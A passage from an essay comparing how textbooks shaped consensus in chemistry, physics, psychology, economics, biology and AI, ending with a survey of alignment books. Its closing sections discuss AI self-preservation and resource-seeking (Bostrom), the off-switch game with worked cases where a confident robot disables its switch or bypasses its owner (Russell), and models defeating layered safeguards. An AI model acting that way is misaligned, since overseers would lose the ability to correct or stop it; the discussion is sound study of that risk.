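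Kathryn Olesko did a similar study of Franz Neumann's physics seminar at Königsberg in *Physics as a Calling* (1991). Neumann is known as a theorist, but the seminar records show that he mainly taught exact measurement. His students had to work out the constant errors of their instruments and then estimate the random ones by the method of least squares. Their model was Friedrich Bessel's measurement of the seconds pendulum. Olesko found that the students became so concerned with precision that they sometimes missed quicker and more practical solutions.

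Students at Cambridge and Königsberg could learn the same laws for a pendulum but very different ideas of what a good answer looks like. Their aims also differed, since Cambridge students were competing for a high place in the Tripos, while many of Neumann's students at Königsberg were preparing for the state examination for schoolteachers.

David Kaiser's main example in *Drawing Theories Apart* (2005) is Feynman diagrams, simple line drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about how particles interact. American physics departments had far more graduate students after the Second World War than before, and the diagrams were a quick way to train them. Physicists first used the diagrams in quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, and later made them a standard tool in nuclear and particle physics.

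Kuhn would have welcomed most of this, and Warwick and Kaiser accept his view that students learn by working problems. Their approach, which they call "Foukuhnian", combines this view with the work of the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who described how schools, prisons and armies shape people through constant observation, judgement and examination.

The historian Suman Seth objects that discipline alone can't produce people who discover new things, and Badino and Navarro agree that Kuhn and Foucault both have trouble with this. Kuhn's answer was that well-trained researchers are the first to notice when a theory fails. This explains how they find a problem, but not how they come up with a replacement.

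The differences between universities are harder to fit into Kuhn's account. He wrote that all physicists begin with the same exemplars and diverge later. But he also thought that students learn what a law means from the problems they practise on. If so, two groups with the same textbook but different problem sheets could understand the law somewhat differently from the start.

### Was Kuhn describing his own education?

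Kuhn took his first degree in physics at Harvard in 1943 and his doctorate in 1949. He did his doctoral work with John Van Vleck. Galison notes in *Practice All the Way Down* that Van Vleck had written the textbook on the magnetic and electric quantities Kuhn was calculating. Badino and Navarro think Kuhn's view of textbooks almost certainly came from this training. A student of theoretical physics is likely to see a textbook as a collection of formulas, theorems and techniques. They say Kuhn seems to have generalized from the Western university teaching of his own day to all times and places.

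Shapiro gives the related explanation that Kuhn wrote *Structure* when the United States wanted schools to produce scientists who could compete with the Soviet Union. This can only be part of the explanation. Wang notes that Kuhn gave eight public lectures in Boston in 1951, six years before Sputnik, and that the first already contrasted textbook science with creative science.

Where Kuhn got an idea doesn't show that it is wrong. The HPS&ST Newsletter (2022) also traces the origins of *Structure* to his teaching in Conant's case-study programme, which was very different from his own education. The stronger criticism is that his evidence was narrow. Wang concludes that his theory suits physics and chemistry better than sciences that overlap with social science. This limitation matters for alignment because the field draws on philosophy and the study of institutions as well as computer science.

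Olesko (2006), in *Science Pedagogy as a Category of Historical Analysis*, argues that historians of science teaching would do better to start from Ludwik Fleck than from Kuhn or Foucault. Fleck offers three categories: experience, sensation and cognition. For example, someone looking down a microscope for the first time sees a confusion of shapes, but after enough practice with a teacher, they see bacteria. The student has acquired some concepts, but has also learned to see the bacteria and gained experience handling slides. Kuhn said similar things about learning to see forces in a new situation, so he and Fleck differ here mostly in emphasis.

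Olesko's other reasons distinguish Fleck from Kuhn more clearly. Fleck stressed the cultural setting of science teaching, which Kuhn largely left out, and he had an account of how publishing helps form scientific ideas. This makes it easier to explain the Ottoman merchants and the Italian laws. Olesko also points to new research that dates the crucial change in textbook production to the eighteenth century, whereas Kuhn thought textbooks became common only in the early nineteenth.

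Fleck is an awkward replacement for Kuhn in one respect, because he wrote mainly about handbooks for specialists, although Badino and Navarro treat these as his medium of scientific teaching. But his remark that the plan for selecting and arranging results in a handbook also guides later research applies well to a young field. In his account, the plan affects which approaches look promising and which scientists get prominent positions. On this view, a canon could help create agreement that did not exist when it was compiled.

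### What is left of the three tests

The test of shared exemplars is still the best of the three. Historians have, if anything, strengthened the case for it, since Warwick, Olesko and Kaiser all found that exercises and techniques affected how people did research. But the test only works if the teachers are independent of each other. Karl Hall has shown that Lev Landau and Evgeny Lifshitz's *Course of Theoretical Physics* helped form a Soviet school with its own problems and techniques. Someone who looked only at Soviet courses would have found a settled canon that belonged to just one school. Similarly, two alignment courses that copied their exercises from a third should count as one piece of evidence.

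Teachers also choose exercises partly because beginners can do them. Friedrich Kohlrausch spent four years at Göttingen testing physics experiments on students and keeping careful records of how they responded. He then published his laboratory manual in 1870, and it had gone through 24 editions by 1996. Exercises chosen this way work in a classroom, but they may or may not be the ones researchers consider most important.

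A field can fail the test of whether textbooks have replaced original papers for reasons unrelated to disagreement among its researchers. Mendeleev's students, for example, lacked an up-to-date textbook because translators couldn't keep up. It is more informative when teachers have a good, recent textbook and still assign the papers, because they must want something from the papers that the book doesn't provide.

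A textbook's account of its field's history is weak evidence, and the historians give more reasons to distrust it. Mendeleev outlived his competitors, which, according to Gordin, let him help shape the story of the periodic table. A textbook that names him alone as the discoverer may partly reflect how long he lived. Shapiro's point also applies, since a publisher may change the historical chapter to suit a new kind of student.

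A textbook alone cannot show whether its author was following a consensus or helping to make one. Kaiser compares the usual way of reading old textbooks to sprinkling iron filings near a magnet, which reveals the shape of the magnetic field without affecting it. He suggests that textbooks may instead have helped narrow a confusing range of possibilities to something like a single path. To tell which happened in a particular case, a historian has to date the agreement independently of the book, using research papers, letters or evidence of continuing disputes.

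## Did textbooks in other young fields come before or after consensus?

Textbooks came before consensus in some fields and after it in others. In some fields, rival textbooks competed for decades while researchers agreed on very little. Chemistry, quantum physics, psychology, economics, molecular biology and artificial intelligence each had influential early books, and historians can say roughly what researchers in each field agreed on at the time, though some of the evidence is poor.

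### Chemistry before and after Lavoisier

Andreas Libavius, a German schoolmaster and physician, published *Alchemia* in 1597. The followers of the physician Paracelsus treated chemistry as a mystical art and practised it in secret, mostly at royal courts. Libavius wanted universities to teach it openly, according to Linda Hall Library's *Scientist of the Day*. He took what seemed most useful from a mass of obscure alchemical writing and explained it clearly. The University of Illinois, in its description of the first edition, calls the book the first chemical textbook in the modern sense.

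Owen Hannaway argued in *The Chemists and the Word* (1975) that Andreas Libavius's textbook made chemistry a distinct subject of instruction by giving it definitions and an order that any teacher could follow. *Andreas Libavius and the transformation of alchemy*, a review of Bruce Moran's 2007 study, describes how Hannaway contrasted Libavius with the Paracelsian Oswald Croll.

Some of this account now looks too tidy. Young (2008), who also reviewed Moran's study, points out that Libavius defended the transmutation of metals, which he thought as natural as a caterpillar's transformation. *Alchemy vs. chemistry* (1998) warns historians against assuming that "chemistry" in this period meant something like the modern discipline. *Alchemia* may have made chemistry teachable, but chemists still disagreed after it was published. According to *Libavius (or Libau), Andreas*, he was soon caught up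 in an international quarrel among Paracelsists, anti-Paracelsists, followers of the ancient physician Galen, and Hermetics. He answered one hostile pamphlet with a 926-page book.

Antoine Lavoisier's *Traité élémentaire de chimie* (1789) came out during a more definite dispute. Most chemists had believed that a burning substance gives off something called phlogiston. Lavoisier argued that the substance combines with part of the air, which he named oxygen. In one experiment in the book, he heated mercury for twelve days in about 50 cubic inches of air. The air lost 7 or 8 cubic inches, and 45 grains of red powder formed on the metal. When he heated the powder more strongly, he got back 41½ grains of mercury and 7 or 8 cubic inches of a gas in which a candle burned brilliantly.

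In the preface to *Elements of Chemistry* (English translation, 1790), Lavoisier wrote that he had only meant to extend a paper on reforming the names of chemical substances. The new names helped his argument, because a student who learned to call a red powder "oxide of mercury" also learned Lavoisier's explanation that it was mercury combined with oxygen.

Lavoisier already had important allies. Guyton de Morveau gave up phlogiston in 1786, as Bensaude-Vincent (1990) notes in *A view of the chemical revolution through contemporary textbooks*. Antoine Fourcroy's textbook reached its third edition in 1789, and Jean-Antoine Chaptal's first appeared in 1790. Crosland, in *Lavoisier and the 'Annales de Chimie'*, therefore treats the *Traité* as one of several textbooks of the new chemistry. Lavoisier and his colleagues also started a journal, the *Annales de chimie*, in 1789, at a time when the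 editor of another French journal was attacking their theory. Crosland thinks a journal could be more influential than a book because its editors could repeat their message every month.

Crosland says that chemists generally accepted the basic oxygen theory by 1800. So the *Traité* came out in the middle of the change, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the journal, the new names and the other textbooks. The agreement also had limits. Lavoisier thought all acids contain oxygen, but his ally Claude-Louis Berthollet published evidence against this in their own journal.

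### Quantum physics changed faster than its textbooks

Arnold Sommerfeld's *Atombau und Spektrallinien* (*Atomic Structure and Spectral Lines*, 1919) grew out of popular lectures he had given during the First World War. At that time physicists had Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons can move only on certain orbits. When an electron drops from an orbit with energy E₂ to one with energy E₁, the atom emits light of frequency ν, where

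hν = E₂ − E₁

and h is Planck's constant. This worked very well for hydrogen. It worked badly for most other atoms, and nobody could explain why only those orbits were possible.

Max Born complained to Sommerfeld in 1920 that a lay reader of Sommerfeld's book would think some things, such as the models of the hydrogen molecule, were in order when they were not. Sommerfeld kept revising the book, and by the fourth edition, in 1924, it had grown from 550 pages to more than 800. By then he had largely stopped explaining complicated spectra by electron orbits and gave the numerical regularities instead. Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger replaced the underlying theory in 1925 and 1926, and the fifth edition didn't appear until 1931.

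Many physicists nevertheless first learned quantum theory from Sommerfeld's book. Badino and Navarro describe it as an advertisement for his own version of the theory, which was mostly about modelling atoms. Van Vleck, later Kuhn's doctoral supervisor, complained that spectra were getting attention at the expense of other interesting problems. Born tried to put the older theory on an axiomatic basis in his own book, which came out just as Heisenberg was introducing the new theory.

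The books of the late 1920s taught quantum mechanics in very different ways. Born and Pascual Jordan left out Schrödinger's equation, which is now the usual starting point. At Cambridge, George Birtwistle and Paul Dirac often lectured on the subject in the same semester, yet Kaiser sees "quite a gulf" between their textbooks. Dirac's *Principles of Quantum Mechanics* (1930) became the standard work. Kragh, in *Paul Dirac and Early Quantum Theory*, calls it partisan, because Dirac wanted to shape a theory that was not yet in its final form. Dirac gave only twelve references in 264 pages and didn't indicate which results were his own. He also suggested that certain "holes" predicted by his theory of the electron were protons. In the 1935 edition he changed them to positrons, which physicists had since discovered.

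Kragh also reports that of 43 quantum mechanics textbooks published between 1928 and 1937, 40 covered the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be defined. Only eight mentioned complementarity, Bohr's view that the wave and particle descriptions are both necessary but cannot both apply in one experiment. Students can calculate with the uncertainty principle, whereas complementarity is an interpretation of the theory, so the count shows that the textbook writers agreed mainly on the mathematics. Physicists had a common mathematical theory by about 1930, but they still disagree about what it means.

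### Psychology had textbooks for each school

William James took twelve years to write *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He could build on the work of Wilhelm Wundt, who had published a major German textbook in 1874 and opened a laboratory in Leipzig in 1879. Psychologists had methods for measuring reaction times and sensations, but they had no general theory of the mind and didn't agree on how far a laboratory could help them find one.

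James knew this, and in the shorter 1892 version of his textbook he called psychology "only the hope of a science" and compared it to chemistry before Lavoisier. He gave American students a rich and readable account of habit, emotion and the stream of thought, but psychologists did not all go on to follow a programme based on it.

Several schools of psychology wrote their own textbooks over the next few decades. Edward Titchener, at Cornell, trained students to break down their conscious experience into simple sensations. John B. Watson rejected this method in 1913 and wrote a textbook in 1919 that treated psychology as the study of behaviour. A worked problem from one man's course could look like a mistake in the other's. If a student heard a sudden loud noise, Titchener would have wanted a careful report of the experience, but Watson would have wanted to know how the student moved and breathed.

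In 1931 Robert Woodworth published *Contemporary Schools of Psychology*, a textbook about the field's schools of thought. Behaviourists later dominated much American research, and cognitive psychologists displaced them from the 1950s onwards, but neither group united the whole field. Counts made much later still found that introductory textbooks shared surprisingly few key terms.

### Economics and the book that announced a consensus

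Paul Samuelson wrote *Economics* (1948) for engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had to take a year of the subject. The book taught John Maynard Keynes's 1936 argument that an economy could be stuck with high unemployment because people and firms were spending too little. Many younger American economists accepted this by 1948, but several distinguished older ones did not, and many businessmen thought it was close to socialism.

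Samuelson taught Keynes's theory with a simple model. Suppose that households spend a fixed amount a plus a fraction b of national income Y, and that firms invest I. All income comes from someone's spending, so

Y = a + bY + I

and therefore

Y = (a + I)/(1 − b)

If b is 0.75, an extra $100 of investment raises income by $400. The first $100 becomes someone's income, that person spends $75 of it, the next person spends $56.25, and so on. The model assumes that there are idle workers and factories, since otherwise the extra spending would mostly raise prices. A student could learn the calculation without knowing how controversial that assumption was.

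Lorie Tarshis had tried this before Samuelson with a Keynesian textbook published in 1947, but conservative campaigners lobbied universities to drop it and its sales collapsed. Samuelson's book survived similar attacks, sold millions of copies and became the model for later introductory textbooks.

In the 1955 edition, Samuelson claimed that 90 per cent of American economists had stopped being Keynesians or anti-Keynesians and were working towards a synthesis of the two. This is useful evidence of what he believed, but he was hardly neutral and gave no survey to support the figure. The synthesis lost much of its authority in the 1970s, when inflation and unemployment rose together.

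### Molecular biology had solved its main problem

James Watson's *Molecular Biology of the Gene* (1965) is the best example of a textbook that followed consensus. Watson and Francis Crick had proposed the double-helix structure of DNA in 1953. In 1958 Matthew Meselson and Franklin Stahl showed that each new DNA molecule keeps one strand of the old one, as the structure suggested. By 1961 biologists had found messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to where the cell makes proteins.

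Researchers were still working out the genetic code when Watson's textbook appeared in 1965. DNA has four bases, and cells read them in groups of three, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible groups to specify about twenty amino acids. Marshall Nirenberg and Heinrich Matthaei identified the first group in 1961, and researchers completed the table in 1966. Anyone learning the subject from Watson in 1965 was therefore joining a project with clear rules and only part of the answer missing, which is very close to Kuhn's normal science.

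Watson arranged the material so that students could learn it without reading the original papers in order. He used short statements of fact as section headings, a style many later biology textbooks copied. The book helped turn the work of a fairly small group into a standard university subject. Other biologists, including some of his Harvard colleagues, were much less sure that molecular work deserved so large a share of their departments.

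Even this textbook made an overconfident claim. Watson stated the majority view that RNA never acts as a template for DNA. Howard Temin had already proposed in 1964 that some viruses copy their RNA into DNA, but most specialists didn't believe him. In 1970 Temin and David Baltimore independently found the enzyme that does this, which proved the majority view wrong.

### Artificial intelligence has had several canons

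The first influential teaching book in AI, *Computers and Thought* (1963), was a collection edited by Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman. It reprinted about twenty papers on subjects such as game playing, theorem proving and models of human problem solving. The editors could show students impressive programs without claiming to have a general theory of intelligence. Some contributors wanted to build capable machines, while others wanted to explain how people think.

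Textbooks became more systematic in the 1970s, but they reflected where their authors worked. Nils Nilsson's *Problem-Solving Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), written at the Stanford Research Institute, concentrated on search and logic. Patrick Winston's *Artificial Intelligence* (1977) drew heavily on programs from MIT, where Marvin Minsky was arguing that logic was a poor basis for common sense. Neither book gave neural networks much attention.

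These authors did have some solved problems in common, particularly in search. One that has lasted is the 8-puzzle, a three-by-three board with eight numbered tiles and one empty space. The player slides the tiles until they are in order. The A* search algorithm gives each position n the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of moves made so far and h(n) is an estimate of how many remain, for example the number of tiles still out of place. It always explores the position with the lowest score next. If h(n) never overestimates the remaining moves, the first complete solution A* selects is a shortest one. Two researchers could agree completely about this while disagreeing about whether search had much to do with intelligence.

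Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* in 1995, and it became the standard textbook. By then many researchers used probability to reason about uncertain evidence and compared their systems on shared tests. Russell and Norvig reported this change, but they also tried to unify the field by treating every topic as part of designing an agent, meaning something that perceives its surroundings and acts. The first edition covered neural networks in one of its 27 chapters, together with another method. Russell and Norvig have revised the book several times, and in the 2020 edition they changed how they describe the goals an AI system should have.

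*Deep Learning* (2016), a textbook on neural networks by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, came out after researchers had largely agreed on using deep networks for image recognition. In 2012 a deep network had won ImageNet, a competition in labelling photographs, with an error rate of about 15 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent for the best rival system. Within two or three years nearly all the serious entrants were using deep networks. Researchers did not agree, however, that deep learning would be enough for general intelligence.

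Goodfellow and his co-authors put established practice and current research in different parts of the book. This was sensible, but the book still couldn't cover later discoveries such as the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, which appeared in 2017.

### How certain are the dates?

The table gives a rough date for agreement in each case.

| Field | Influential book | When researchers agreed | What they agreed about | How certain the date is |
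|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Libavius, 1597 | Not in his lifetime | No common theory | Fairly certain |
| Chemistry | Lavoisier, 1789 | About 1800 | Oxygen's role in combustion | Within a decade |
| Quantum physics | Sommerfeld, 1919; Dirac, 1930 | Late 1920s to early 1930s | The mathematical theory, but not its meaning | Within a few years |
| Psychology | James, 1890 | Never across the whole field | Some methods and findings | Fairly certain |
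| Economics | Samuelson, 1948 | About 1955, until the 1970s | A partly Keynesian synthesis | Uncertain, mainly Samuelson's own estimate |
| Molecular biology | James Watson, 1965 | Between 1953 and 1966 | How genes specify proteins | Within a few years |
| AI | *Computers and Thought*, 1963; Nilsson, 1971; Winston, 1977 | Only on particular methods | Search, among others | Uncertain |
| AI | Russell and Norvig, 1995 | Partly, by the mid-1990s | Probability and shared tests | Uncertain |
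| AI | Goodfellow and co-authors, 2016 | Between 2012 and 2015 | Deep networks for tasks such as image recognition | Within a few years |

These dates rest on different kinds of evidence. The date for molecular biology depends on experiments, the one for deep learning on what competitors used, and the one for chemistry on when individual chemists changed their minds and what they wrote afterwards. Historians of chemistry get different answers depending on whom they count. The nineteenth-century historian William Whewell wrote that all the most eminent men of Lavoisier's time accepted his theory, but Joseph Priestley, who had produced oxygen, defended phlogiston until he died in 1804.

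Bensaude-Vincent describes a study by D. R. White and H. G. McCann of how chemists cited each other. By 1785–88, before the *Traité* came out, several French chemists had risen close to Lavoisier at the top of the citation chains. This suggests that his group was already prominent, though people also cite work they think is wrong.

A list of famous textbooks will also make textbooks look more influential than they are, because it leaves out the less successful ones. We remember Samuelson and have mostly forgotten Tarshis because Samuelson's book succeeded. Six fields are also too few to show which pattern is usual.

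### Three patterns of timing

Some textbooks appear after specialists already agree. James Watson's is the clearest example, and the parts of *Deep Learning* about established practice are another. In these cases, the author's main achievement is to make the subject easier to learn. Such a book can still contain mistakes, but they are mostly ones that specialists share.

In other cases, the author used the textbook to produce agreement. Lavoisier and Samuelson wrote theirs while many of their colleagues were still unconvinced, and Dirac used his to win acceptance for his own way of presenting quantum mechanics. Libavius wanted to establish what chemistry was and how to teach it, even though he couldn't settle its theory. Mendeleev's *Principles of Chemistry* partly fits this pattern, since he had a new system of the elements to promote by the time he finished it.

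Several textbooks can also serve rival schools, as they did in psychology after James. AI in the 1970s was a milder case, because the textbook writers disagreed about what mattered but shared some techniques. The quantum books of the late 1920s presented one theory in different ways, though for a few years they looked like the work of rival schools. Schrödinger and others had shown in 1926 that the competing versions of the theory gave the same results.

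A single book can fit more than one pattern. Russell and Norvig followed an existing agreement about probability and tried to produce one about agents. It is therefore better to classify a textbook's main claims separately than to classify the whole book.

### How to tell the patterns apart while a field is still changing

Historians know how these stories ended. Someone studying a young field doesn't, and has to look for evidence that is available now.

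As with older textbooks, the most useful evidence is what researchers were writing just before the book came out. If they, including former opponents of a claim, already used it without defending it, the author was following consensus. If they were still arguing about something the textbook presents as fact, the author was either trying to settle the question or writing for one side. If the author says in the preface that the field needs a new foundation, that is also a good clue that the book came before consensus.

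Adoption can help separate those last two possibilities. A book that produces agreement should spread to teachers who didn't start out in the author's school of thought. If each school keeps its own book, the books are probably serving rival schools. In alignment, for example, it would be some evidence that a textbook was producing agreement if teachers of agent foundations and teachers of machine-learning engineering both chose it and taught the same chapters.

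Another way to compare two textbooks is to imagine a student trained on one trying the problems in the other. If the only difficulty is notation or missing background, the books may be teaching the same subject, as the quantum textbooks were. If the student's answer counts as wrong because the other author rejects the method, as Titchener and John B. Watson would have rejected each other's, the books belong to different schools. This is harder to check when a textbook has no exercises.

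New editions are informative but easy to misread, because a textbook can change a lot even in a healthy field. Sommerfeld rewrote his book because atomic physics was changing so fast, and physicists valued him for keeping up. The important difference is between adding cases to a stable set of solved problems and replacing the problems and the standard for a good answer. Sommerfeld was doing some of both by 1924, when he dropped the orbits and kept the numerical rules.

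None of this shows that a textbook caused an agreement. Testing that would mean comparing similar universities that adopted the book at different times, to see whether opinions changed first where students had used it. Even then, the results could be skewed because teachers tend to choose books they already agree with. Agreement can also take years to form. Chemists reached general agreement about eleven years after the *Traité*, and Samuelson was announcing a synthesis seven years after his first edition. An alignment textbook that is only a year or two old is too new to judge fairly in this way.

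## Do the leading books describe the same problem?

We can already compare what the alignment books teach, though it will be years before anyone can say whether one has won over teachers from outside its author's school. Each author has to decide what the problem is, what causes it, what would solve it and what counts as evidence. Nearly all the books warn that a machine can do harm by pursuing a poor stand-in for what people want, but they agree on little else.

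### Bostrom's control problem

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was for a time the only book-length introduction to alignment theory, according to *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanations for newcomers. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as a system that vastly exceeds human intelligence in virtually all areas. He calls the problem of building such a system without a catastrophe the control problem. The Oxford Martin School's description of the book, also titled *Superintelligence* (2014), compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas.

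Bostrom's diagnosis combines two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the book, gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. Bostrom uses the second claim, instrumental convergence, to explain why even a silly goal would be dangerous. He lists five intermediate goals that would help with almost any final goal: staying in existence, keeping the same goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

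Even both claims together don't get us to a catastrophe, since a system could want all the world's resources and be unable to take them. *The Central Argument*, a diagram of the book's reasoning that goes under the heading *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, therefore includes a further premise about the system's power. Bostrom supports this premise with a simple account of growth:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

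Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the effort doubles and the difficulty stays the same, intelligence grows twice as fast. A system that could do its own AI research would add to this effort, so its intelligence might grow very rapidly.

Critics most often attacked the claim that one project would suddenly produce a superintelligence. Brundage reports three objections. The economist Robin Hanson thought innovation was too widely distributed for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Katja Grace found little evidence of a strong relationship between a technology's funding, a rough measure of effort, and how fast it improves. Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stop intelligence from increasing further. None of these objections concerns orthogonality, so a critic could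 accept that a badly aligned superintelligence would be dangerous and still doubt that one project would suddenly produce it.

Bostrom divides possible solutions into limiting what a system can do and shaping its goals. Developers could limit a system by confining it, restricting its intelligence or installing tripwires that shut it down. They could shape its goals by writing them directly, keeping them modest, or having the system work out what people would want if they had thought more carefully. Bostrom finds that many of the obvious ideas fail. His colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of an AI told to keep people safe and happy that might seal them in concrete coffins and supply them with heroin. Brundage thought none of the better solutions was close to being usable.

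Bostrom argues mostly from thought experiments, analogies and surveys of expert opinion. He had little alternative in 2014, because there was no system to test. He sets no exercises, and it is hard to imagine what most of them would be.

### Russell's off-switch argument

Stuart Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for general readers too, but he also hoped to change how AI specialists think. He defines the problem of control as keeping power over machines more powerful than we are. He traces it to his field's definition of intelligence as the extent to which a machine's actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. If people give the machine the wrong objective, making it more intelligent makes the result worse.

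He illustrates this with the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. A developer who tells one to maximise clicks may expect it to find items that each user likes. But the algorithm can also get more clicks by making users more predictable, and people with extreme views tend to be more predictable. Russell counts the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. The mechanism is plausible, but it is much harder to show that its effects have been that large.

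Russell's proposal starts from a new definition, under which a machine is beneficial to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. According to *Summary of Stuart Russell's new book Human Compatible*, he adds three design principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from human behavior.

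Russell's best-known argument for this design is about off-switches. A robot with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off-switch because, as he puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016), which Russell wrote with three colleagues at Berkeley, works out when an uncertain robot would leave the switch alone. The robot can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or press the switch.

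Suppose a household robot is considering selling its owner's old piano while she is out. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that she would be pleased, making the sale worth +10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that she loves the piano, making the sale worth −20. The robot's job is to get the best result for her, and switching itself off is worth 0.

If the robot sells the piano at once, the expected value is

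0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = +1

This is better than switching itself off. But if it waits, the owner will let it go ahead when she wants the sale and press the switch when she doesn't, so the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = +7

The robot does better by 6 if it leaves the switch working. In general, if U is the value of the action to a perfectly rational human, the advantage of waiting over the next best option is the smaller of two quantities:

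Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

For the piano, the first quantity is 0.7 × 10 = 7, the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off. The second is 0.3 × 20 = 6, the expected harm the owner prevents by having the switch. Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains as long as it thinks the action might be good or bad.

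The gain comes from what the owner knows. If the robot were instead switched off at random half the time, waiting would be worth only +0.5, and the robot would do better to sell the piano immediately. This is why Hadfield-Menell and colleagues distinguish between a person switching the robot off and a bolt of lightning doing so.

### What if the owner makes mistakes?

The result is weaker when people choose badly. Say that the robot has learned more about its owner and is now 99 per cent sure that she wants to sell. Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and waiting for a perfectly rational owner is worth 9.9. If the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth

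9.9(1 − e) − 0.2e = 9.9 − 10.1e

This is more than 9.7 only if e, the owner's error rate, is below about 2 per cent. With the robot's original beliefs, the limit was about 46 per cent. A robot that is nearly certain therefore has a reason to bypass any owner who isn't almost always right.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human lets the robot go ahead with probability

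1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. If β is 10, the owner allows a sale she wants about 73 per cent of the time and one she would hate about 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 4.4 to the robot that is 70 per cent sure, which still beats +1. For the robot that is 99 per cent sure it is worth about 7.2, so that robot would sell the piano without asking.

Sometimes we would want this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off-switch. But a machine that wrongly believed it understood people would reason the same way about adults. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the model to a human who first communicates a preference, from which the robot estimates what she wants. In this version too, a robot facing a fully rational human never disables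 the switch. With a less rational human, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain, and the second piano robot shows that uncertainty isn't always enough.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of alignment research, has objected that a system would stop deferring once it had learned all it could from people, even if what it had learned was wrong. The argument also starts with a robot whose goal is to do what is best for its owner, and nobody can simply write that goal into a neural network. The argument is therefore better evidence about what kind of system to aim for than about how to build one.

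The off-switch argument has nevertheless made its way into a textbook. Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* that the first edition of his AI textbook with Peter Norvig closed with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?", which mentioned good and bad outcomes but came to no firm conclusion. In the preface to the 2020 edition, he and Norvig say they used to define AI's goal as building systems that try to maximise expected utility, with human designers supplying the objective. They no longer assume that the objective is fixed or that the system knows it. The system may have to learn what to maximise, and should behave well while it is still learning.

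Russell and Norvig have changed how they describe the aim of their field, and they include a version of the off-switch game in a chapter on decision-making. The change goes less deep than the preface may suggest, because the field's methods could not change as quickly. Most of the techniques in the book still need a goal that somebody has specified. In the 8-puzzle, for instance, the program is given the exact arrangement of tiles it must reach.

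### Hendrycks and the risks to society

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, starts with society rather than a single machine and covers the many ways AI could cause harm on that scale. Hendrycks aims to bring together scattered knowledge about AI risk and make its main ideas more precise. The center's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), which announced the book and its course, lists four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, an AI arms race, careless organisations and rogue AI systems.

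Only one of his eight chapters focuses on making an individual system safe, and another covers which goals an AI system should have. Other chapters teach ideas from older subjects. Students learn from safety engineering how to manage failures that are unlikely but very damaging. The chapter on complex systems explains why it can be hard to predict how an AI system will respond to outside pressure, or what goals may emerge in it.

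The chapter on collective action shows most clearly how his diagnosis differs from Bostrom's and Russell's. A small made-up game gives the idea. Two companies each choose whether to test a new model thoroughly or to release it early:

| | B tests | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A rushes** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 more by rushing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore rush and get 1, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. This can happen even if both companies know how to make a model safe, so Hendrycks looks for solutions in regulation and international agreements as well as in better machines.

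Hendrycks calls his text skimmable and somewhat modular, and lets readers choose their chapters. This suits a mixed class, but the 2011 critic of AI textbooks complained about the same feature in earlier books, because later chapters in a mature subject's textbook depend on the earlier ones. CRC Press recommends the 562-page print edition (Hendrycks, 2025) for advanced undergraduates and postgraduates. Students on the Center for AI Safety's first course met in small groups for nine weeks and then spent four weeks on a project of their own.

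*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), a free online textbook from the French Center for AI Safety, is the closest thing to a rival to Hendrycks's book for the same readers. It divides the risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic problems, and groups the countermeasures in the same way. But it gives more space than Hendrycks does to alignment as researchers practise it, with five of its nine chapters forming a technical sequence on evaluations, specifying goals, generalisation, scalable oversight and interpretability. A student would learn much more about goal misgeneralisation from the *Atlas*, and probably more about game theory from Hendrycks.

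Grey and colleagues don't expect any single safeguard to be enough, so they recommend several layers. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in a thousand gets past all three. Independence is the weak point, because a model that understood all three safeguards and wanted to get past them might defeat them together. Far more failures would then get through. How much protection the layers offer therefore depends on whether the danger is an accident or a model working against the safeguards, which is one of the main points on which these books differ.

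### LaCroix puts superintelligence in an appendix

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025), the philosopher Travis LaCroix treats value alignment as a problem that already exists and has little to do with superintelligence. He covers superintelligence, existential risk and the control problem in an appendix, and gives AI safety one of the book's twelve chapters, among the approaches he criticises. Three other chapters cover objectives, information and the people whose goals are at stake, with sections on bias, opacity and the human costs of AI.

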